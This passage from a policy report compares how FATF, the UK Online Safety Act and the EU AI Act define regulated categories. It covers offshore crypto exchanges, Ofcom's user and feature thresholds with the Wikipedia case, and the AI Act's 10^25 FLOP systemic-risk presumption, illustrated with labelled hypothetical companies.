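The share of respondents that banned some or all VASP activity rose from 11% in 2023 to 23% in 2026. FATF allows bans, but a country with one must still find and punish those who ignore it. FATF's July update contradicts itself on how well countries do this. Its summary reports no progress in acting against illegal operators, while its main text reports that 16 of 21 countries with full bans had acted, up from 9 of 17 a year earlier. A ban can also drive users to offshore platforms that the country does not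 supervise. This happened in Nigeria, which largely kept its banks from dealing with VASPs between 2021 and 2023. In 2025 it gave its securities regulator power to license VASPs instead.

### Which country must license the company

A crypto exchange can incorporate in one country, keep its staff in another and serve customers in many others. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (March 2026) calls the place of incorporation the home jurisdiction and the places where customers live the host jurisdictions. FATF requires the home jurisdiction to license or register the company and lets host jurisdictions decide whether to do so as well.

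Countries have used this choice in different ways. Of 114 that told FATF when they require a licence or registration, 50 cover only VASPs created or located on their territory, 39 also cover some offshore VASPs, and the rest have other arrangements. The rules for offshore firms differ too. Take an exchange incorporated in the Seychelles, with no offices elsewhere:

- In Argentina it must register if it uses an ".ar" web address, aims its services at residents, has arrangements for receiving their money, or earns more than 20% of its worldwide turnover from business involving them. Any one of these is enough.
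- In Japan it must register to serve residents at all, and needs a local office to do so.
- In the EU it cannot offer its services without setting up there and obtaining authorisation, but it may serve a customer who approached it entirely on his own initiative.
- In Australia the law does not prohibit it from serving residents, and it could not register there without a permanent establishment.

All four places start from FATF's definition of a VASP, but they disagree about which VASPs each of them should regulate. As a result, an exchange that does the same business with all its customers is a regulated VASP for some of them and not for others.

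### How companies use the gaps

Regulatory arbitrage means structuring a business to fall under the lightest available rules. OKX, one of the world's largest exchanges, is the best-documented example in FATF's March report. Its operating company was based in the Seychelles. Its official policy was to block American customers, but it sought them anyway. From 2017 to November 2022 it let customers trade without identity checks. Even after it began introducing them, some of its staff told Americans how to get round them with false information. In February 2025 OKX pleaded guilty in the United States to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and agreed to pay more than $504 million.

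Some corporate groups make it hard to tell which of their companies is responsible for a customer. When Spanish authorities asked locally based VASPs about certain customers, the firms replied that a foreign branch of the same group served those customers. The supposed branch was an independent data-processing company with no VASP licence, and it disputed that a foreign authority could ask it for anything. German police had a similar problem when they traced about €800,000 in suspected drug money to an offshore exchange. The exchange referred them to one foreign country and then, for a related account, to another. About four months passed before the assets reached the authorities.

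Customers, like companies, can move out of a regulator's reach. In 2022 India began taxing income from virtual assets and made platforms withhold 1% of each transfer. Much of the trading then moved to unregistered platforms abroad, according to analyses supplied by regulated firms, which had lost the business and had an interest in saying so. Tax, rather than money-laundering rules, prompted the move, but the customers still left the platforms that India supervised.

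Because governments chose which cases to submit, these cases don't show what share of the world's trading escapes supervision. TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, told FATF of "preliminary indications" that offshore VASPs have significantly more exposure to illicit funds than local ones. Offshore firms often dispute the authority of regulators in host countries or ignore them. In 2025 New Zealand wrote to 20 offshore firms that served its residents, and 12 argued that its rules didn't apply to them because they had no physical presence there. When the UK's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 150 firms before extending its advertising rules to crypto in 2023, only 24 replied.

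A host country with a large market has more leverage. Binance, the biggest exchange, paid American authorities over $4.3 billion in 2023 to settle charges that included failing to register. After Japan's regulator warned Binance about serving residents without registration, it bought a locally registered company and moved its Japanese customers there. Smaller countries can ask app stores to remove an exchange or tell banks not to deal with it. But FATF concedes that a host has limited power if the home jurisdiction does not supervise the company.

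### How FATF puts pressure on governments

If a home jurisdiction neglects its duty, FATF can only examine it and publish its findings. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other member countries review a country's laws and practice and rate it on each Recommendation. Follow-up reports record whether the country has corrected the faults. This is a much stronger check than the EU had on national lists of essential services, because the examiners come from outside the country and the ratings are public.

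The ratings for Recommendation 15 measure technical compliance, meaning whether the necessary laws, powers and procedures exist. The Seychelles, where OKX had its operating company, was rated "largely compliant" in 2026. This is a sign that the haven now has proper laws, but it does not establish that the Seychelles can control a global exchange whose customers and managers are elsewhere. Evaluations can also correct a government's overly favorable account of itself. Belgium reports that it has a licensing law, VASP inspections and the travel rule, yet assessors rated it non-compliant in 2025.

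In March 2024 FATF added a second form of publicity, a table of what its members and other jurisdictions with large virtual asset sectors have done about VASPs. A jurisdiction outside FATF qualifies if it has over 0.25% of global trading or ranks among the top 30 for ownership and use of virtual assets. The 2026 edition covers about 97% of the world market. Of the 63 jurisdictions in it with a rating, 34 (54%) are compliant or largely compliant, compared with about a fifth of the other jurisdictions that assessors have examined.

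That difference is reassuring, since laws matter most where most trading happens. The table can't have contributed much to it, because 21 of the 34 good ratings date from before 2024. Richer countries with experienced regulators would probably have complied sooner anyway. FATF observes that places with less administrative capacity struggle most, and publicity does little to help a government that lacks the staff to write the rules.

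FATF's best-known sanction is public listing. It keeps a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring and a "black list" of those it considers most dangerous, and foreign banks tend to treat customers from listed countries with more suspicion. But a country's place on a list depends on its whole system against money laundering, and Recommendation 15 is only one of forty, so a government can neglect crypto and stay off both lists. In its July update, FATF names assessment, risk analysis and capacity building as tools for improving compliance on virtual assets, but gives no evidence that listing has affected that compliance. It also suggests a more direct penalty, that countries consider treating every VASP from a badly regulated jurisdiction as high-risk. This would make havens less attractive places to incorporate, even if they didn't reform.

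### What would carry over to AI

Some people want to copy FATF for AI, and the VASP definition has features worth copying. The definition has lasted since 2018 in a fast-moving industry and gave countries with very different legal systems a common starting point. An AI law could likewise define a provider by function, as a business that gives customers access to a general-purpose model. New model designs would not make that wording obsolete.

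Defining frontier AI services by function would, however, cover far too many companies. A firm of any size that holds other people's coins can launder money, so the activity is a fair sign of the risk. But the largest AI developers give access to a general-purpose model, and so does a start-up running a small model that anyone can download. A model's danger depends mostly on its capability, which can't be judged from the service's function. Legislators would still need a compute threshold or some other test to separate frontier services from the rest.

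FATF's exclusions would also cause problems in AI. FATF could leave out software developers because laundering happens when somebody handles a customer's money, but some of the danger in AI arises in the developer's own laboratory, before there is a customer. A definition limited to services for others would not cover Alder, the invented company that kept its largest model for its own traders, or a developer that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download and run. Once a model is published, there may be nobody with "control or sufficient influence" over how people use it, and authorities' record with decentralised exchanges gives little reason to expect them to find a responsible person.

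Location also affects enforcement differently for AI than for crypto. Most crypto customers eventually want ordinary money, which gives a host country's banks leverage over offshore exchanges. A foreign AI service delivers its product directly to the user's screen, so a host country would have to rely on app stores, card payments or blocking the website. But a frontier developer can't easily move to a haven, because it depends on enormous data centres and scarce staff. The duty to license would therefore fall on a few home countries, chiefly the United States and China. If either refused to license its developers, careful licensing in a country like the Seychelles wouldn't make up for it, and most other governments would be in New Zealand's position, writing to companies that deny local rules apply to them.

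## Categorised services in the UK Online Safety Act, where a regulator advises and a minister decides

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 creates a flexible category within a single country, so nobody has to reconcile the choices of different governments. The Act splits the decision about the category's boundaries between a regulator and a minister, who took more than two and a half years to produce a list of the services in it.

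The Act applies to search engines and to "user-to-user" services, where people see what other users post. All of these services must act against illegal content, and those that children are likely to visit must also protect children from harmful content. "Categorised" services, which fall into categories 1, 2A and 2B, have further duties. The Act does not say how large a service in each category must be or what features it must have.

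Category 1 services have the most duties. They must let adults verify their identity and filter out unverified users. They must also protect journalism and political debate, act against fraudulent advertising, apply their own terms of service, and publish an annual transparency report. Parliament added these duties after removing the bill's provisions on "legal but harmful" material.

### From the statute to the register

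The procedure is in Schedule 11 and the sections around it. Johnson (2025), in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, the High Court judgment on a challenge to the thresholds, sets out the steps for Category 1:

1. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has six months to research how easily, quickly and widely users' content spreads, and how user numbers and features affect this.
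2. Ofcom advises the Secretary of State on the thresholds and publishes its advice.
3. The Secretary of State puts draft regulations before both Houses of Parliament, and makes them once both have approved.
4. Ofcom assesses individual services and enters those that meet the thresholds in a public register.
5. Ofcom writes codes of practice and guidance on the extra duties. A duty that needs a code does not apply until the code is in force.

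The minister therefore sets a general rule and Ofcom applies it. Ofcom cannot add a service or leave one out based on how dangerous it seems.

### The 2025 thresholds

Ofcom delivered its advice in February 2024. It had found that two features do most to spread content: a recommender system, which selects or ranks what each user sees, and a way for users to forward or re-share other people's posts. Ofcom thought a recommender system was enough for content to spread easily on a service with a very large audience, but that a smaller service needed both features for the same effect.

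Ofcom recommended thresholds of 34 million UK users, about half the population, and 7 million, about a tenth. It called the choice of numbers a matter of "regulatory judgement" and estimated that 12 to 16 services might qualify. The minister adopted both numbers in the UK Government's *Threshold Conditions Regulations* (2025), which also contain the tests for the other two categories.

| Category | Average monthly UK users | Other conditions |
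|---|---|---|
| 1, first route | more than 34 million | uses a content recommender system |
| 1, second route | more than 7 million | uses a content recommender system and lets users forward or share other users' content |
| 2A | more than 7 million | is a search engine, except for certain specialised ones that search selected sites on one topic |
| 2B | more than 3 million | lets users send each other private messages |

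The average normally covers the six months before Ofcom begins its assessment. Anyone in the UK who opens the relevant part of the service in a given month counts, however briefly they stay.

Suppose a recipe site called Dogwood has 6.1, 6.5, 6.9, 7.3, 7.7 and 8.1 million UK users in six successive months, an average of 7.1 million. An algorithm ranks the recipes that users post, but users can't forward them or message each other. Dogwood is not in any category. It then adds a button that lets users repost other people's recipes to their followers. If the average is still above 7 million when Ofcom assesses the site, Dogwood belongs in Category 1, even though its recipes and audience haven't changed. It could leave the category by removing the button.

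A company can apply this test to itself more easily than it could judge whether its service was "essential" under the EU's first cybersecurity directive. But the test also gives companies a reason to avoid certain features, even useful ones.

### The dispute over small, risky services

Both routes into Category 1 require millions of users, so a forum with 50,000 members can't qualify even if it encourages suicide. Parliament had made it possible to include smaller services. The bill originally required a service to meet conditions about both user numbers and features, but the House of Lords changed this in 2023, and the final Act requires only one of the two. Ofcom nevertheless took the view that it had to recommend a user number, and it put one in both routes.

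In March 2024 the Secretary of State who first received the advice complained that it would probably cover Amazon but not Pornhub, and that "small but risky services are not covered". Her officials replied that other parts of the Act dealt with pornography and child protection, and that Category 1 was for services with a significant influence on public debate. She had accepted the advice by May, when the prime minister called an election.

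Peter Kyle, who became Secretary of State in July, asked about suicide forums and received further advice on them. He approved Ofcom's thresholds on 17 September 2024.

There is a reasonable case for his decision. According to Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026), small services still have to deal with illegal content and, where relevant, content harmful to children, and Ofcom can take enforcement action against them. Some Category 1 duties would also do little to make a dangerous forum safer. One proposed measure, described in WiredGov's *Ofcom's Additional Duties for Category 1 Services*, would let adults choose not to see content that promotes suicide, which is of little use on a site that people visit to find such content.

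Other duties could have helped, however. A transparency report would tell Ofcom and the public more about how a small forum operates, and requiring the forum to apply its own terms would give Ofcom another ground for acting against it. Kyle also did not use the option that the Lords had created. The parliamentary record lists a "non-fatal" motion objecting to the regulations, meaning one that could register disapproval without blocking them.

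Ministers were just as worried about large services that posed little risk. Baroness Jones, a minister in Kyle's department, was concerned that the thresholds might cover Google Maps, Google Photos, Amazon and eBay. Officials looked for ways to exclude such "outliers", including online encyclopaedias, but feared that any exception made without further research would create a loophole. Ofcom believed it had no power to do that research until the first regulations were in force. Ministers therefore had to choose between accepting the advice and departing from it without new evidence. Jones accepted it "reluctantly", writing that "our hands are largely tied by the constraints of the Act".

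### Wikipedia's challenge

The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that hosts one of the outliers, Wikipedia, challenged the regulations in court in May 2025 together with a volunteer editor. Wikipedia had about 26 million UK users a month, far above the lower threshold, so its status depended on its features.

The regulations define a recommender system as one whose algorithms determine, "or otherwise affect", how users may encounter each other's content. Wikipedia's New Pages Feed lists and sorts new articles so that volunteers can check them and stop poor material from spreading. Few readers see the feed, but it uses algorithms and arguably affects what people encounter. If Ofcom treated it as a recommender system, and something like the "cite this page" tool as a sharing function, Wikipedia would be in Category 1.

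Wikimedia mainly feared the duty to let users filter out content from people who had not verified their identity. Eleven people wrote the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on Queen Elizabeth II, and removing the unverified contributors' edits could leave nonsense. Wikimedia said it might have to disable features or turn away about three-quarters of its British users to stay out of the category. It also argued that the risk was low, since it received 664 requests to remove material across all its projects in 2024 and was required to comply with four.

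Wikimedia and the editor made four legal arguments:

- The minister had not properly considered how the features affected the spread of content, because he overlooked services where they were marginal.
- The thresholds were irrational.
- Applying them to Wikipedia would violate freedom of expression and other human rights.
- The regulations wrongly treated a charity like a profitable social media company.

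Johnson dismissed the claim on 11 August 2025. He held that the Act required only a general assessment of how features affect the spread of content, and that ministers had known the thresholds would include some harmless services and miss some harmful ones. Nobody had offered a worked-out alternative. Wikimedia wanted the test to count only features "integral" to a service, but had not said how to identify them.

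He did accept one of Wikimedia's points, that broad numerical rules are most common where officials must decide thousands of cases, as in the benefits system, while Category 1 would probably have fewer than 20 members. Parliament could have let Ofcom judge each service individually, but it had chosen general criteria, and the minister had to work within that choice.

Johnson refused to let the human rights arguments proceed, because the claimants had not shown that the regulations covered Wikipedia. Neither side had asked him to decide that question, so he left it to Ofcom. He also left open whether the extra duties would be lawful if they applied. He wrote that the ruling was not a "green light" for rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia's operations. If categorisation by Ofcom left Wikipedia unable to continue operating, the minister might have to amend the regulations or exempt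 a class of services.

The court also suggested ways for Ofcom to avoid that outcome. For example, Ofcom might decide that volunteer moderators are not "users" while moderating, or that a recommender system counts only if it serves users generally. Ofcom had no discretion to exempt Wikipedia, but the regulations were worded loosely enough to give it some choice in how to interpret them.

### The register of July 2026

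Ofcom told Wikimedia on 10 July 2026 that Wikipedia was not currently in Category 1. In *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act*, Wikimedia's lawyer Bradley-Schmieg (2026) attributes this to "a novel reading of the law". Ofcom had not yet published its reasons. Since Wikipedia has well over 7 million UK users, Ofcom presumably found that the site lacked a recommender system, a sharing function or both, as the regulations define them.

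Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* has 11 services in Category 1: Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Quora, Reddit, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok, WhatsApp, X and YouTube. Four are in Category 2A. The 24 in Category 2B include Pornhub, eBay, the parenting forum Mumsnet and the exercise app Strava. Amazon and Google Maps are not on the register. Someone had asked Ofcom under freedom of information law why it had not categorised either by July 2025, but Ofcom refused to provide the records.

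Wikipedia is on a separate list of "emerging" Category 1 services, which have no additional duties. Ofcom uses the list to watch services that have reached 75% of a user threshold. A service with at least 25.5 million users is listed for its size alone, but one with at least 5.25 million is listed only if it already has both a recommender system and a sharing function. Dogwood would therefore not have been on the list before it added its button. Ofcom can use the list to anticipate growth, but not to anticipate when a medium-sized service will add a feature.

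Bradley-Schmieg wants a formal, permanent exemption for public-interest projects, because Ofcom could reassess Wikipedia at any time. The minister can exempt a type of service if he considers the risk of harm low, so the exemption would not require a new Act.

### How long it took

The Act received royal assent on 26 October 2023, and the register appeared 988 days later.

| Step | Date | Months after royal assent, rounded |
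|---|---|---|
| Ofcom sends its advice | 29 February 2024 | 4 |
| Minister approves the thresholds | 17 September 2024 | 11 |
| Regulations come into force | 27 February 2025 | 16 |
| High Court dismisses Wikimedia's claim | 11 August 2025 | 22 |
| Ofcom sends companies its provisional decisions | late March 2026 | 29 |
| Ofcom publishes the register | 10 July 2026 | 32 |

The technical research was the quickest part. Ministers and Parliament then took a year to adopt the numbers Ofcom had proposed, partly because of the election. Officials prepared 14 written submissions for ministers in the process.

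The court case delayed the register by longer than the case itself lasted. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that companies had expected the register in the summer of 2025. The court ruled within about three months of the challenge, but Ofcom then added a stage in which companies could comment on its provisional decisions. Figueiredo (2025), in *Platforms won't know UK online safety obligations until mid-2026 under new plan*, reported that the case had led Ofcom to rethink its approach to proportionality. The extra stage may have prevented some mistakes, but several companies have still appealed against their categorisation, according to Mondaq's *Challenging Ofcom Under The Online Safety Act*, and an appeal suspends the relevant duties until the tribunal decides it.

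Many of the duties were still under consultation when Ofcom published the register. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), gives mid-2027 as the expected date for full implementation, more than three and a half years after royal assent. Later changes to the thresholds should be faster, because Ofcom now has the power to do further research and the register already exists, but the minister would still need new advice from Ofcom first.

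### AI chatbots

Ofcom has already put ChatGPT Search on the register in Category 2A, as a search engine with more than 7 million UK users, but stated that it had not found that the extra duties cover everything else ChatGPT does. OpenAI may therefore have extra duties for answers that draw on a web search but not for answers from the model alone. The EU also classed ChatGPT as a search engine when it designated the service by user numbers in August 2026, as ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Becomes First AI Chatbot To Face Tougher EU Rules* (2026) reported.

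Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* summarises Ofcom's position that the Act does not cover a chatbot if it lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and does not generate pornography. This gap became a political problem after people used Grok, the chatbot on X, to make fake nude images of real people. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that Ofcom acknowledged it lacked sufficient powers to act against Grok.

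Parliament responded with a new delegated power in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. The UK Government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains that the new section 216A of the Online Safety Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations that bring unregulated generative AI services under that Act. The minister can exempt some types of service, set thresholds for others, and impose duties similar to the existing ones on illegal content. The regulations can cover a foreign service if people in the UK can use it and illegal AI-generated content poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

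This power is broader than the one over categories because the minister can use it to amend the Online Safety Act itself. The memorandum describes consultation and a vote in both Houses, but it does not describe any compulsory research by Ofcom. The government argued that it did not yet have the evidence to write detailed duties into the bill and did not want to wait for another bill. A critic quoted by Tech Policy Press objected to using such wide-ranging powers for this purpose.

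The minister still has to make regulations before the power affects any chatbot. In October 2026 Woodhouse's briefing described the Act as covering user-to-user and search services, with no separate class for AI.

Section 216A will not create a category for frontier AI, even if the minister uses it. It aims to reduce the risk to UK users from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit or assist the serious crimes that the Act calls "priority offences", which include terrorism and child sexual abuse. Regulations could therefore cover both a powerful chatbot that helps somebody plan an attack and a small companion app that produces illegal images. Alder's trading model, which only the company's own staff use, would probably remain outside the Act however capable it became.

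## The EU AI Act, where the European Commission decides which models pose systemic risk

The EU's AI Act gives one body more control over a category than the UK's Online Safety Act does. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the general test for a model "with systemic risk" and add individual models that the test misses, while Ofcom can do neither for the categories in the UK Act. The AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states, so national governments don't decide what belongs in this category the way they did under the NIS Directive.

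CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, recounts that the original draft of the AI Act regulated AI systems by the context in which people use them. After ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, lawmakers added a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and form part of many products. As a working test, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOPs of compute and can generate language.

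Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models and reduce the risks they find. Pinsent Masons quotes the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a link to "high-impact capabilities" and a significant effect on the EU market. That effect can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, security or fundamental rights.

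### How a model enters the category

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged by technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the models in the category may therefore change as the field advances and as society adapts to more capable models.

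A company can't easily compare its model with its rivals' best, least of all before training it. Article 51 therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test, or of learning that its model will meet it.
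2. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model belongs to the category.
4. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out.
5. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

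Suppose Alder reserves enough chips on 1 March for a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the duty to notify extends to the planning phase, because developers have to allocate the computation for a large run in advance. Alder should therefore notify the Commission by 15 March. If it waited until the run passed the threshold, the Commission would have little warning, since a large cluster can reach the threshold in under 12 days. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also proposed notification when a developer commits resources to pre-training, the main stage of training, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the Commission's research centre. They thought developers needed clearer guidance on how certain they must be that a run will exceed the threshold.

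Providers have a narrow right to contest the presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on these rules in July 2025. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities. A company that trained a large model inefficiently has a plausible case, because it can show that the model performs well below the frontier. A company with a very capable model and good safeguards seems to have a weaker one, because the safeguards don't make the model less capable.

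### Designation by name

The second route lets the Commission designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The panel consists of independent experts whom the Commission selects, as Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing, explains. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training
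- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a substitute for it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how well the model learns new tasks, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
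- the number of registered end users

The annex's only figure is the 10,000 business users, and it doesn't rank its criteria. The small model behind Alder's chatbot took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train, a fifth of the threshold. But the chatbot has 60 million users, and if 12,000 European businesses like Birch also rent the model, the annex presumes that the model has a high impact because of its reach. The Commission would still have to decide whether that impact matched the impact of the most advanced models. User numbers alone might not be enough, since the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. In the UK, by contrast, a service that passes the user threshold and has the listed features is in Category 1 regardless of Ofcom's opinion of it.

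Alder trained its trading model with 20 times the threshold amount of compute, but the duties mostly apply to models that a provider places on the EU market, and Alder uses this one only internally. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, exempts some purely internal uses of a company's own model. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. If the trading model counts as general-purpose at all, Alder could cite the exemption, while the Commission could cite the passage on systemic risk.

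A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons. Article 52 does not offer this option for a model that was classified under the compute presumption and has since fallen behind the frontier.

### Who can change the threshold

The Commission changes the threshold by delegated act, a form of legislation that lets it amend or supplement the non-essential parts of an EU law. Article 51 requires it to do this "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission can also supplement the benchmarks and indicators, and Article 52 gives it a similar power over the Annex XIII criteria. The Act sets no date for a first review of the threshold, so the Commission largely decides for itself when a change is necessary.

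Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from every member state before adopting an act changing the threshold, then sends it to the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers. Either body can block the act within three months, and can extend that period by another three. An objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament, or a qualified majority in the Council, which here means at least 72% of the countries (20 of the 27) with 65% of the population. Neither body can substitute a different number, and no single government has a veto. If neither body objects, the new threshold takes effect without a vote, whereas British ministers needed both Houses to vote for their thresholds. The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power altogether.

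### How many models exceed 10²⁵ FLOPs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, has published the most detailed counts. Its *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4, from March 2023, as the first model at this scale. *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), last updated that October, put the number likely to exceed the threshold at "a few". By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33. It thought another 22 were below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule them out.

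Better searching explains part of the increase. At least a dozen of the 33, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, had already come out by October 2024. Epoch AI also counts a model and its later variants as one, and it includes models even if nobody offers them in the EU, so its total is only a guide to how many notifications the Commission should expect.

The individual estimates are also rough, and Epoch AI rated only nine of the 33 as high-precision. Where developers published too little, Epoch often inferred training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, so an outsider relying on the estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold. The Commission has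 better information than outsiders when providers notify it, because they must send information showing that they meet the test. If a provider doesn't notify, the Commission has to rely on similarly rough estimates.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOPs, the threshold that several American laws use. Its median projection was about 30 models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, with scenarios for 2030 ranging from 61 to 528. All of those models would also exceed the EU's lower threshold, as would many smaller ones. Epoch AI concluded that a regulator with a fixed threshold would have to expand its capacity or let the threshold move.

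### Calls to raise it, and the Commission's response

In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the presumption, although Article 52 already contains one.

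Raising the compute threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOPs, in mid-2025 would have removed the presumption of systemic risk from at least 23 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. The list gives compute estimates for 25 of them, and only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, exceed 10²⁶. The 23 include both models from the French company Mistral, at an estimated 1.1 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was only a few months old.

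Better algorithms are an argument for lowering the threshold. Epoch AI cites estimates that they reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At those rates, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOPs to reach at the end of 2023 would have taken between 1.5 × 10²³ and 2.3 × 10²⁴ by the middle of 2026. The threshold should still rise if the category is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, and the Act's comparative definition of high-impact capabilities favours raising it. But a model doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a stronger one, so if the category is meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger, the threshold should fall unless society has become better at coping with them.

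The Commission has moved slowly on the compute threshold. It planned to brief national governments in September 2025 and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note that made a review of the threshold a priority for the year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and governments had urged an update, but the Commission still hadn't committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. When the EU amended the AI Act in July, it left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged, and the text in force on 27 July still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

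Six days later the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules, which providers had already been required to follow for a year. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and the power to have a model withdrawn from the market. It describes technical discussions with providers as the "first tool of choice". An outdated threshold may have little effect on companies while officials rely mainly on discussion, but it matters more once the Commission starts to impose fines.

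### What training compute leaves out

Changing the threshold would not fix the weaknesses of training compute as a measure. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists gains in efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine the threshold. CERRE also objects that a one-dimensional threshold departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how a technology works.

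One weakness of the Act's presumption of systemic risk is that it leaves out the computation that reasoning models such as o1 use to answer users. A recital of the Act counts the computation used to improve a model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning, which settles a question that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about synthetic data. Epoch AI thinks that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini all probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOPs to train, so the presumption can miss a model like o1-mini despite its strength in coding and mathematics.

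Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small model to match the performance of a larger one, for example by having the larger one write the training data, as Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains. Suppose that Alder's trading model, with 500 billion parameters, writes two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the small model to learn from. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so this costs

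2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

Adding that to the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs used to train the small model gives 4 × 10²⁴, still well under the threshold. The total would be far above it if Alder also had to count the 2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs used to train the larger model, the source of much of the small model's knowledge. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines treat a smaller variant of a general-purpose model as general-purpose too. This prevents a company from avoiding the basic duties by shrinking its model, but as the law firm describes it, the rule concerns the lower of the Act's two thresholds, not the one for systemic risk.

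Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model someone else trained becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, that means more than 10²⁵. If the original model has systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOPs. Thousands of businesses like Birch adjust a model for their own product, and the rule keeps them from being treated as its provider. However, training that uses far less compute than the threshold can remove a model's safeguards or make it much better at one dangerous task.

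Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute only has to work as a first filter, the role *The California Report* preferred for it. The AI Act provides for a second stage, in which a provider can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. In principle, this answers much of the criticism, because the Commission could add o1-mini or a distilled model to the category without changing the threshold.

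In practice, the compute threshold decides most cases. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is in the category unless its provider proves that it is an exception. Officials or the scientific panel have to notice a model below the threshold and build a case for including it. Models with high-impact capabilities belong in the category at any level of compute, so the provider of a small but very capable model should also notify the Commission. But that provider has no agreed benchmark for judging whether its model qualifies, and the Commission postponed work on criteria that could have helped. Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold regularly with ongoing expert advice. That would correct the threshold sooner, but only closer examination of individual models can deal with distillation and modifications that need little compute.

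### Why the Commission supervises models and countries supervise most products

Under the AI Act, the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the products people use, such as software that sorts job applications or helps diagnose a disease.

There are good reasons for the split. A developer usually offers the same model throughout the EU, so one government's decision would affect customers everywhere. If each of 27 authorities judged Alder's model separately, they could repeat the disagreements over Cedar, and few could hire enough people able to test it. The danger from a medical or hiring system depends more on where and how people use it, and countries already have regulators for medicines, energy and banking. Finland has given AI duties to several existing bodies, including its Energy Authority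 and Medicines Agency, while Cyprus has given them all to its Commissioner of Communications.

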